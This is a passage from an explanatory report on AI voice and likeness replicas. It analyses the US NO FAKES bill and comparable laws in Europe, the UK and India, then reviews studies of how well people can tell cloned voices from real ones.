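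The focus on the public also limits what the bill could do about fraud. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its two lead sponsors, has presented it as a way to stop scammers. The bill would clearly cover a fake advertisement in which a celebrity recommends an investment. It probably wouldn't cover a phone call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice, because the caller hasn't made the clone available to the public. Fraud is already a crime, which gives the grandmother some protection, but the grandson would get no new claim.

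The bill would also make a company liable for offering a product that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people or has little other commercial use, or for marketing a product for that purpose. The website with ready-made clones of 50 pop stars would probably meet all three tests. A general cloning service would meet none of them, and the bill would protect it from being held liable for what its customers published merely because it had supplied the tool. Illinois's law is stricter with suppliers that know about a customer's violation.

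A social media company or other host of users' material would be liable only if it had received a formal notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. Anyone else would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. An ordinary user who shared a clip in good faith could escape liability by deleting it promptly after learning that the replica was unauthorised.

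The committee also added a defence for voices and faces that match a real person's by chance, which Public Knowledge calls the digital doppelganger problem. The resemblance must be "purely coincidental", and the real person must either lack public recognition or have a voice or likeness with no commercial value. The defence would cover a developer whose invented narrator sounded like a little-known dentist. If the narrator sounded like a film star, the defence would not apply, and the developer would have to rely on not having known. It is unclear whether a resemblance is "purely coincidental" if the training data included a podcast by the dentist.

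ITIF had wanted a narrower definition of a replica to protect game developers. The committee kept the definition but made a smaller concession, excluding characters that players create or customise inside a game from "user uploaded material". A game with a character editor would therefore be less likely to count as a platform for users' uploads and so take on a platform's duties.

### Exceptions, and why a label is not enough

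The bill exempts replicas in genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. It also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest". It allows fleeting uses, and it allows advertisements for exempt works if the replica is relevant to them. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

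Documentaries and biographical films may show a replica of a real person as that person, and may fictionalise to some degree. They lose the exception if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. A further limit applies to replicas in songs that accompany a film, unless the First Amendment protects the use.

Telling the audience that a replica is AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence. If it were, a company could clone a singer's voice for a whole album, print "made with AI" on the cover and keep the money. The rule fits a law meant to give people control over their replicas, because labelling the album does not mean the singer agreed to it.

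But a label could help a director who relies on the documentary exception. Suppose a director uses a voice clone to re-create a politician's private telephone call, with a caption throughout the scene stating that no recording exists. The caption wouldn't be a defence on its own, but it would help to show that the scene gave no false impression of authenticity. The director would be taking a much bigger risk if the caption appeared only in the closing credits.

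"Consistent with the public interest" is the vaguest phrase in the exceptions. Courts could read it merely as a description of what satire and criticism usually do, or as an extra test that requires a judge to decide whether a particular joke was worth making. Deleting the phrase would make the exception safer for comedians and do little harm to people with a genuine complaint.

### Notice, removal and return

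The bill borrows its removal process from US copyright law. Suppose the teacher from the previous section finds the clip in which a pupil used a clone of her voice to make racist remarks. She would send the platform a signed notice that identified her and the clip, gave her contact details and stated her good faith belief that the replica was unauthorised and that no exception applied. She could sign it electronically and would not need a lawyer.

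The platform would then have to remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" to keep its protection from liability. It would also have to tell the pupil. A site built mainly around users' uploads would have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's *digital fingerprint*, a code that identifies one specific file or piece of material. If the platform used a cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the file would produce a different fingerprint, so a cropped or recompressed copy would not match. The platform could choose a method that recognizes altered copies, but the bill doesn't require it to do so or to search generally for replicas.

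If the teacher didn't know who had posted the clip, she could ask a federal court's clerk for a subpoena to make the platform identify the account holder. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge first deciding whether the clip was unlawful. That would make it easier to sue anonymous defendants, which is hard under state law. It would also let a politician find out who runs an anonymous satirical account, even if the satire was lawful. The politician would have to swear to use the name only to protect rights under the bill.

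Getting a clip back would be much harder than getting it removed. The person who posted it would have to sign a counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, state under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform could still leave the clip down, because the bill covers only a platform that "opts to" restore the material, although Donaldson writes that the platform restores it if nobody sues within 14 days. A platform that chose to restore it would have to wait *at least* 14 days, so a satirical video removed ten days before an election could not return in time under this process.

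### Would platforms remove too much?

EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship" on top of platforms' existing removal systems. It also objects to a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style". The second objection goes too far, because the bill's definition covers only realistic and identifiable voices and likenesses, so a singer could not use it against someone who merely borrowed her style.

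The first complaint is stronger because of what a platform stands to lose. If it removes a lawful parody, it owes the comedian nothing under the bill. If it keeps the parody and a court later decides the exception doesn't apply, it may owe at least $25,000 and the other side's legal fees. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica would pay only for actual losses, but the bill doesn't extend this protection to a platform that knew it was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire. Given that risk, a moderator with 500 notices to review would probably delete the parody.

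Supporters can point to the penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented that a clip was unauthorised, or that no exception applied, would owe $25,000 per notice, or actual damages and legal costs if higher. Sending a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. The risk should discourage film studios and record labels from sending thousands of automated complaints, but it might do less to discourage a wealthy politician. The same penalty would also apply to counter-notices, so a comedian who was unsure of the law would risk $25,000 by asking for the video to be restored.

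Senator Ted Cruz raised the speech objection on the Senate floor in September. He asked whether the law might catch satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. Blackburn answered that the bill would not threaten free speech at all and was aimed at scams that would plainly be illegal offline.

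Both overstate their case. A court would very likely find The Onion's satire exempt, but Blackburn's answer doesn't address what happens before anyone goes to court. Congress could drop the notary requirement, require platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, and protect platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies. These changes would meet most of the objection without weakening the right.

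### What a violation would cost

A successful claimant could recover her actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that was higher. The fixed sum depends on who published it:

| Who published the replica | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company or other organisation that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good faith effort to meet its duties | $25,000 per work |
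| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

A platform in the last row would reach the $750,000 cap after 150 displays at $5,000 each. If a court counted each viewing as a display, a clip could reach the cap within minutes, and without the cap a million views would cost the platform $5 billion. The cap applies to each work, so ten clips could cost the platform $7.5 million.

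The large difference between the last two rows is meant to push platforms to set up a removal process. A platform that has one and properly removes the clip after a notice owes nothing.

The first row matters most for the teacher. She could claim $5,000 from the pupil for the clip without proving that she had lost money or that the pupil had made any. If she won, the pupil would also have to pay her reasonable legal fees. She would have to pay the pupil's fees only if she lost and had sued in bad faith. This is much better for her than California's publicity statute, under which the loser pays the winner's fees. A court could also add punitive damages for wilful violations and order the pupil to stop.

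She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the clip, or should have discovered it, compared with one year in New York. The bill would also count as an intellectual property law under section 230, so platforms nationwide would lose their immunity against these claims, and the disagreement between appeals courts would no longer affect such cases.

The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment, but it would not apply to conduct covered by a licence signed before the day of enactment. Companies would therefore have a reason to get broad, permanent licences signed while Congress was still debating.

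### Which state laws would survive

The bill would override state claims over replicas in "expressive works", but with large exceptions. If state law already allowed a claim regarding digital replicas on 2 January 2025, that claim would survive. Donaldson notes that this protects Tennessee's ELVIS Act, and it should also protect the 2024 changes to Illinois's publicity law. States could still pass new laws on sexually explicit replicas and replicas in elections.

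The bill is more likely to override the newest state laws. Montana's and Washington's took effect in 2026, so people there might lose their state claims over a cloned voice in a song or film. They would probably keep their claims over an ordinary advertisement if courts decided that it was not an expressive work, a term the bill does not define.

The Midler rule should survive because it dates from 1988. But a defendant could argue that claims under it concern human imitators and so were never claims "regarding a digital replica". If that argument succeeded, someone in Greene's position would have to rely on the federal right, and would face arguments about whether the voice was a replica of their own.

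### Where the bill stands

Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the latest version as the bill's fourth appearance in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025. The law firm thought new supporters in media and technology might give this version its best chance yet. *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, a statement from the record labels' trade body, RIAA, lists AI developers, unions and child safety groups among the bill's supporters.

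The committee's vote was unanimous, but several members had doubts, and a unanimous floor vote was not certain. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla commented on the duties the bill would impose on platforms.

In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was offering to support NO FAKES, along with a children's online safety bill and age verification, if Congress blocked state AI laws. That could have been a bad trade for people worried about replicas, depending on which state laws Congress blocked. According to Raw Story, Cruz told the president that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

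On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass NO FAKES on its own by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee, and offered to keep working on it with her. Her co-sponsor Chris Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". In November, as Galindo reported, the talent agent Bryan Lourd was still urging Congress to pass it.

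If the bill hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may not make much difference, because the bill has sponsors in both parties. A Senate leader willing to give the bill floor time for an ordinary vote would help more, since Cruz could not then stop it simply by objecting.

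### Sexual images are already covered

Congress has acted more quickly on sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Social media companies and similar websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

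A victim can therefore now get a fake nude removed for free, without proving who made it. The deadline is firmer than the one in NO FAKES, and moderators can recognise the material more easily. However, the act has no counter-notice procedure for people whose lawful pictures are removed, and it doesn't let victims sue the publisher or the platform for money.

The DEFIANCE Act would fill part of that last gap. It would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes sexual deepfakes of them in order to share them, or who shares them. Fixed damages would be $150,000, or more in the worst cases. The Senate passed the bill without objection in January 2026, but it also needed House approval. It had not become law by 30 September, when Cruz described Take It Down as the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted.

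The damages proposed in DEFIANCE are 30 times what NO FAKES would make an individual pay for one replica. That seems right, because a sexual deepfake usually does far more harm than an unauthorised song. If DEFIANCE failed, NO FAKES would still help victims, because its exceptions don't protect sexually explicit replicas.

### Denmark's likeness amendment

The closest European counterpart to NO FAKES is Denmark's plan, announced in 2025, to amend its Copyright Act. The amendment would ban publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. It would cover everyone, with separate protection for artists' performances, and protection would continue for 50 years after death. Satire and parody would remain legal.

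The government originally proposed that the amendment take effect on 31 March 2026. Because this was only a target date, a Dane who wants to rely on the new right would first need to check that it is in the Copyright Act now in force.

Under the amendment, the teacher could demand that the pupil take the clip down and could seek compensation under Denmark's ordinary rules. She could also report the clip to the platform. Denmark mainly needs to make the replica illegal, because the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to accept and handle reports of illegal content, whereas the American bill has to create its own removal system. The fixed $5,000 would have no Danish equivalent, and a lawsuit might cost her more than she won.

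### The EU's duty to disclose

The EU's AI Act deals with deception more than consent. Under Article 50, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can be brief enough not to spoil the work.

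The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 also requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. In 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet the marking requirement, but it did not propose delaying the disclosure duty.

The AI Act requires companies to label AI replicas, while NO FAKES would require the consent of the person replicated. A European company that clones an actor's voice without her consent meets its duty under Article 50 if it labels the result, but an American company that did the same would be liable to her under NO FAKES. If she had consented, the American company would not need a label under the bill, but the European company still would. A country needs both rules to address both consent and deception.

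Article 50 would hardly help the teacher. It doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, as the pupil presumably did. If a company had done it, she could complain to a national authority, which could fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the article would give her no compensation.

### Data protection

Data protection law gives an ordinary European more options. If a company holds recordings of her voice, she can ask what it has, where it came from and who has received it, and the company normally has a month to answer. Potter complained partly that she couldn't see what happened to her voice, and a request like this requires the company to give at least some answers. She can also ask for deletion, although the company may refuse if it has another legal ground for keeping the data.

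Complaining to the data protection authority costs nothing. Courts can award compensation for distress as well as lost money, but the person must prove she suffered some harm. In the teacher's case, the pupil could not easily rely on the exemption for household activities, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that it doesn't cover publishing someone's data to the whole internet.

The same court increased platforms' legal risk in December 2025. A user of a Romanian website had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court held that the website's operator was itself responsible under data protection law and should have checked such sensitive advertisements before publishing them. A victim of a sexual deepfake could try the same argument, although the case didn't involve a replica.

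Unlike property rights, data protection law was written for databases, so it is awkward to apply to a trained model. A company can delete a recording fairly easily, but it may argue that a model trained on thousands of voices no longer contains anybody's personal data. National authorities also have long queues, and a slow answer is of little use while a clip is spreading.

### Britain's missing personality right

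The UK has kept most of the EU's data protection rules but has no general right to one's image or voice. Celebrities rely on *passing off*, a claim against businesses that mislead customers about where a product comes from or who has endorsed it. The singer Rihanna won such a claim against the retailer Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph. The courts accepted that, in the circumstances, shoppers would think she had approved it.

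Passing off requires a reputation that customers recognise, so it would not help the teacher and would do little for a voiceover artist like Potter. The teacher could sue for defamation, which is expensive, or complain to the data protection regulator. Criminal law offers stronger protection against fake sexual images. A 2025 act makes it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, so the law there covers images made privately, which NO FAKES does not.

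Equity and other campaigners want a personality right to fill the gap in the law. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether existing law gave people enough control over replicas. The argument for a new right is that an unknown person's voice is now as easy to copy as Rihanna's. The main argument against it is that companies would buy up the right, but this objection is much weaker if Parliament forbids outright sale, as the American bill does. The right would give voice actors a claim that doesn't depend on fame, customer confusion or a union contract.

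### India's court orders

Indian judges have developed a form of personality right without a statute. In 2023, the Delhi High Court ordered websites and unknown defendants to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice without permission, including through AI. In 2024, the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh against platforms that offered AI versions of his voice.

A judge can grant these orders before trial and direct them at people nobody has identified yet, which helps when copies keep appearing under new names. But the judge may hear only the celebrity's side before material comes down, and a satirist may not know about the case until then. The judges have also stressed the commercial value of fame, so a teacher could not count on the same treatment, even if she could afford to go to court.

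Her better option in India is to complain to the platform. India's internet rules cover impersonation, including artificially altered images, and let the affected person ask for removal directly. Platforms originally had 24 hours to act, but the government cut this to two in February 2026. By comparison, Take It Down allows 48 hours and covers only sexual images. The two-hour deadline leaves a platform almost no time to work out whether a clip is a malicious fake, a joke or a genuine recording that the person in it wants to disown.

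## Can people tell a replica from the original?

Rules on replicas often depend on whether an audience would believe the replica is real. The NO FAKES bill covers only "highly realistic" imitations of identifiable people, and the EU's disclosure duty applies to content that would falsely appear authentic. Most of the recent experiments on whether people can spot replicas use voice clones. Listeners usually do somewhat better than chance, but only barely better in some tests of good clones.

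### Is it him, and is it real?

Suppose a grandmother gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice. She makes an *identity judgement* when she decides whether the voice is his, and a *naturalness judgement* if she wonders whether a person or a computer is producing it. The clone may fool her on only one of these. She might recognise her grandson's voice in a crude clone but notice that it sounds like a machine, or hear a polished clone as human but not quite like him.

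Barrington and colleagues tested the two judgements separately, using their ElevenLabs clones of 220 Americans. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The clips averaged about five seconds, with different words in each half of a pair, and the researchers didn't tell listeners that some voices might be AI-generated. When both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, the typical listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone, the typical listener still answered "same" for 83% of pairs, which the researchers summarise as about 80%. The typical listener answered "same" for only 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to every pair.

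Another 300 people judged naturalness, hearing one clip at a time. Half the clips were clones. The listeners knew that some were AI-generated and had heard two examples of each kind beforehand. They correctly identified 67.4% of the genuine clips and 60.8% of the clones, and about a fifth did no better than guessing on the clones.

A larger and newer test found clones less convincing on identity. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures, using clones made with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial tool. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time when they compared a clone with a genuine recording of the same speaker, and only 69% of the time when they compared two separate genuine recordings of one speaker.

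The difference between the two studies' results probably has a lot to do with how the genuine recordings were made. Barrington's speakers recorded all their clips for the same online task, presumably with the same microphone, so their real voices were easy to match. Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, where a person's mood, audience and equipment vary. The studies also used different cloning tools, so they can't show whether clones have become better or worse at capturing identity.

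These baselines would matter in a case like David Greene's. Suppose his lawyers commissioned a survey in which 40% of listeners thought that Greene and Google's podcast host were the same man. That result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same" for 26% of genuine pairs in which two different people shared a gender, an age group and a broad type of accent. A useful survey would also ask listeners to compare Greene's voice with those of other public-radio hosts, and with a recording of his own voice from another day.

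### How to score a listener

The share of cloned clips that a listener identifies is a poor measure of skill, because someone who calls every clip fake will identify them all. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the percentage correct on real clips and the percentage correct on cloned ones. Anyone who guesses, or gives the same answer every time, scores about 50%.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 British residents 40 real voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones of the same speakers, each clone made from about four minutes of speech. Each voice read one sentence. Listeners correctly called 62% of the real voices human, but they also called 58% of the clones human. They were therefore right about 42% of the clones, and their balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 52%.

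*Sensitivity*, or d-prime, separates a listener's ability to hear the difference from a general habit of trusting or doubting. It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of how human it sounds, and that the listener answers "human" when this impression passes some personal threshold. The impressions from real voices form one bell curve and those from clones form another. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

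d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

*H* is the share of real voices that the listener calls human, and *F* is the share of clones that the listener calls human. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With Lavan's averages,

d′ = z(0.62) − z(0.58) = 0.305 − 0.202 ≈ 0.10.

At a sensitivity of zero, the curves coincide and the listener can't tell the voices apart. At 1, a listener with no bias either way would be right about 69% of the time. Lavan and colleagues calculated sensitivity for each listener separately and also got an average of 0.10, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. When they repeated the test with other AI voices mixed in, listeners judged 72% of real voices and 70% of clones to be human, and average sensitivity was 0.13.

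Barrington's averages give a much higher sensitivity, about 0.73, although both teams used ElevenLabs' instant cloning. One likely reason is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real recordings and the clones. Barrington and colleagues left these sounds in, which seems to have helped listeners. Every listener correctly classified six of their clips, all genuine recordings with background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Lavan's result is probably the better guide to a polished advertisement or audiobook, and Barrington's to an ordinary recording.

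People's judgements of real voices also depend on what else they hear. Lavan and colleagues first mixed the 40 real voices with AI voices that imitated nobody, and listeners called 81% of the real ones human. When a different group heard the same recordings mixed with clones, the figure fell to 62%.

### Are listeners getting worse?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues combined much of the older evidence, covering 56 papers and 86,155 participants. Average accuracy in detecting fakes was 55.5% across all media and about 62% for audio. But *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that the audio figure came from only eight results and had a wide margin of error. The audio figure is also based on fakes made with tools that few people would choose now.

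*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) provides a better comparison over time. In an online game, 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, and the researchers compared the results with a 2021 version of the game. Players caught nearly as many fakes as before but were much more likely to call genuine speech fake. The researchers conclude that people have become more distrustful of speech in general, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

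| Test | Correct on real clips | Correct on fakes | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 game, in Müller and Choong | 72.7% | 72.9% | 73% | 1.21 |
| 2026 game, in Müller and Choong | 64.1% | 71.2% | 68% | 0.92 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67.4% | 60.8% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 42% | 52% | 0.10 |

The sensitivities, calculated from the average percentages, suggest that distrust is only part of the explanation. Greater suspicion alone would have led players to catch more fakes as well as reject more real clips. With the 2021 sensitivity and the 2026 score on real speech, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%, so real and fake clips also became harder to tell apart. The newer collections of real clips used in the 2026 game may be part of the reason.

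The average also combines tools with very different detection rates. Players caught 76.8% of fakes from one family of speech models but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for ordinary people to use. Both versions of the game showed the more convincing fakes more often, so the overall figures aren't based on a random sample of the fakes in circulation.

Suspicion also does harm when people mistake a real person for a replica. A grandmother who has read about voice cloning might hang up on her grandson when he calls from a borrowed phone after an accident.

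### Does it help to know the speaker?

One might expect a relative or friend to catch a clone that would fool a stranger. The evidence for this is thin and inconsistent.

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 28 Spanish listeners could tell real clips of celebrities from cloned ones. For Spanish interviews, accuracy was 76.7% when listeners knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But with so few listeners and only 20 such clips, the test could have missed a real benefit from familiarity. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

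*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as a clone only 37% of the time. Listeners had five possible answers, including "no idea", so the figure isn't directly comparable with results from tests that force a choice. It still suggests that knowing someone from lectures doesn't give much protection against being fooled by a clone of their voice.

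Close friends seem to react differently from strangers to cloned voices. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 of these people rated their own and their friend's voices. They rated the clones lower than the real recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, tended to prefer the clones. The friends may have heard that something was off, but the experiment measured their impressions, and a person can dislike a recording without realising it is fake. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, found that people respond faster to familiar voices, but faster responses aren't necessarily more accurate.

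Familiarity with a speaker could plausibly make a clone easier or harder to detect. The grandmother knows how her grandson usually talks, so she may notice an odd rhythm or a word he never uses. But she also knows that he sounds different when he is ill, tired or crying. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two varied recordings of that speaker for two people. The same skill could lead her to explain away a flaw in a clone that would have bothered a stranger.

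### Language, length and style

Listeners do worse in a language they don't understand. López-Jareño's Spanish listeners correctly judged 65.8% of Spanish clips but only 55.2% of Japanese ones, and 24 of the 28 knew no Japanese. Being a native speaker seems to matter less than understanding the language. Müller and Choong found that native English speakers had no significant advantage in their English-language game, although they had one in 2021.

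Spontaneous speech is harder to fake than reading aloud. In López-Jareño's study, listeners scored 66.0% on interviews and 55.1% on audiobooks. The researchers made at least three clones of each voice and used only the best, as a careful forger would.

Barrington and colleagues likewise found that people judged naturalness more accurately when clips were longer or unscripted. Their unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects in a follow-up with 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which the speaker read a question and then answered it. Accuracy rose with length, but the follow-up was too small to show how much each factor contributed.

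In the identity test, longer clips made people more likely to answer "same", counting clones and genuine recordings together. A grandmother who listens longer to a clone of her grandson's voice has more chances to notice that the speech is artificial, but she also hears more that sounds like him.

### Practice, distraction and confidence

Practice helps a little if people learn the right answer each time. Müller and Choong's game showed players the answer after every clip, and accuracy rose from 67.0% in players' first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may not be due to practice, because people who were good at the game had more reason to keep playing.

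Brief training without feedback seems to do even less. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 young Mandarin speakers judge sentences before and after a 12-minute session of labelled human and AI recordings. Sensitivity to human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The clearer change was that people answered "AI" more often, perhaps because two-thirds of the training clips were AI-generated. After the training, electrical activity recorded from the scalp differed between human and AI speech as early as 55 milliseconds into the sound. This suggests that the brain can pick up differences that people can't yet use in their answers. A longer course with feedback might teach people to use them, but this hasn't been shown.

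Mild distraction made little difference to how well people could tell cloned voices from real ones in one study. Gohsen and colleagues trained clones of four newsreaders on at least an hour of speech each and played clips to 30 people. Accuracy was 68% when people only listened and 66% when they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. It rose to 75% when the voice accompanied news footage that didn't show the newsreader, but everyone did the video part last, so practice may explain some of the rise. The digit task is also much less distracting than a scam call claiming that a relative is in jail.

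People's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether they are right. López-Jareño's listeners were more accurate when they felt sure, but this wasn't true of the Japanese clips. Gohsen's listeners were right 60% of the time even when they gave the lowest confidence rating and had no other task to do. People probably have some sense of when they are guessing, but not enough to rely on feeling certain.

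### Older people and people with hearing loss

Barrington's listeners were between 18 and 77, and age made no measurable difference. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend either, although older players had done worse in 2021. Neither finding is very reassuring about older people, because few took part. The average age in Barrington's study was 35, and Müller and Choong's players were mostly young too. Only six of the listeners who gave Tang and Groh their age group were 65 or over.

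There is even less evidence about hearing loss. Lavan, López-Jareño and Yang all tested only people who reported no hearing problems. Tang and Groh included 121 people who rated their hearing as poor or fair, but didn't report their results separately. Someone who misses high-pitched sounds would probably also miss some flaws in a clone. Blind people scored only slightly above chance in the two experiments that Gohsen and colleagues review, which also included people with low vision, although one might expect blind people to be unusually good listeners.

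### Faces and video

People seem to be worse at telling whether a face in a still picture is real than whether a voice is. Barrington and colleagues cite experiments in which viewers did no better than chance, and Lavan and colleagues describe others in which people judged AI-generated faces to be human more often than real ones, an effect psychologists call *hyperrealism*. Lavan and colleagues tested voices for the same effect and didn't find it overall, though listeners rated a few clones as more real than the people they imitated.

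Those experiments mostly used generated faces of nonexistent people, so they tested only whether the faces looked natural. A replica also has to look like a particular person, and viewers who know that person can compare it with their memory.

Results for video with sound vary much more. Barrington and colleagues cite research in which participants barely beat chance with clips of people talking, and a large experiment in which participants scored 80% or more on political speeches. Participants did worse on the speeches when they had only the sound. But politicians are unusually familiar, and viewers may have judged whether the politician would say such a thing. The fake speeches came from a 2021 collection, according to Gohsen and colleagues, and viewers would probably do worse against the video models of 2026, which can generate the picture and voice together.

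People may also be more willing to share video deepfakes than audio ones, according to research cited in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026).

### Scam calls

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the grandmother's situation by using scripts for scam calls about banking, tax, a lottery and a prize. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half from AI voices and half from two men reading the same scripts. They answered correctly only 37.5% of the time. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

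The result suggests that these listeners couldn't tell the difference, although the researchers describe it as worse than chance. Listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" for four of the 16 clips and guessed the other 12 would get six right on average, which is exactly 37.5%. Sensitivity was close to zero, which is also consistent with guessing.

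Many participants explained that they took pauses, "ums" and emotion as signs of a real person, but the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both the men and the AI. Participants who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips. For several clips that most listeners misjudged, nearly half the listeners said they were "very confident" in their answer. The AI voices were generic, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone would mistake a clone for someone they knew.

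Most of these experiments also used cleaner sound than a telephone provides. An ordinary phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, including some detail that might reveal a clone. Noise may even help the clone. AIP, a scientific publisher, reports that Patti Adank and Han Wang found voice clones easier to understand in noise than human speakers. Listeners understood 67.5% of the clones' words and 54.1% of the humans', according to PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments*. That experiment measured comprehension, not detection, but a caller who is easier to understand has less need to repeat himself.

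A live call at least lets the grandmother ask questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, because people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. The advice is sensible, but the evidence comes from recordings, and a scammer doesn't have to type the answers. Voice conversion software can change a speaker's voice into someone else's almost instantly while keeping the speaker's natural timing and emotion. A scammer using it could hesitate, laugh and answer questions like anyone else.

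### When nobody gives a warning

In a naturalness test, people know that some of the clips are fake, and their only task is to listen for them. A grandmother who gets a call in her grandson's cloned voice has no such warning and is probably thinking about what has happened to him. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge that people who pay less attention to the voice may be easier to fool, so most laboratory results probably overstate how many clones people would detect in daily life.

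Barrington's identity test avoided part of this problem by not mentioning AI, and listeners accepted most of the clones. But being asked the question still prompted them to listen carefully to who was speaking. In a real scam call, the caller usually begins by saying who he is, may know the names of other relatives, and gives the listener a reason to hurry.

Fakes are also far more common in these tests than in everyday life. About half the clips in most of the tests were AI-generated, whereas nearly all the calls a person receives from relatives are real. Someone who rejected a third of genuine voices, as Barrington's listeners did, would turn away many real callers. People usually have good reason to trust a familiar voice, and that trust is also why voice cloning works.

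A realistic experiment would have to surprise people with a distressing fake call in the voice of someone they love, and few ethics committees would allow that. Researchers could approximate this by asking volunteers to agree to a fake call sometime in the next few months, with a harmless request instead of an emergency.

The grandmother would do better to hang up and call her grandson on the number she already has than to judge the voice by ear. This works however good the clone is. If the caller says his phone is broken, she can call his parents.

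## Can software tell a replica from the original?

Many banks and social media platforms use *detectors*, software that scores a recording for how likely it is to be AI-generated or altered. The best voice detectors now make almost no mistakes on short, clean clips that are wholly real or wholly generated. They miss many more fakes when the clip comes from social media or when only one phrase in it is generated. Most published video detectors that researchers have tested on videos from recent generators do little better than guessing.

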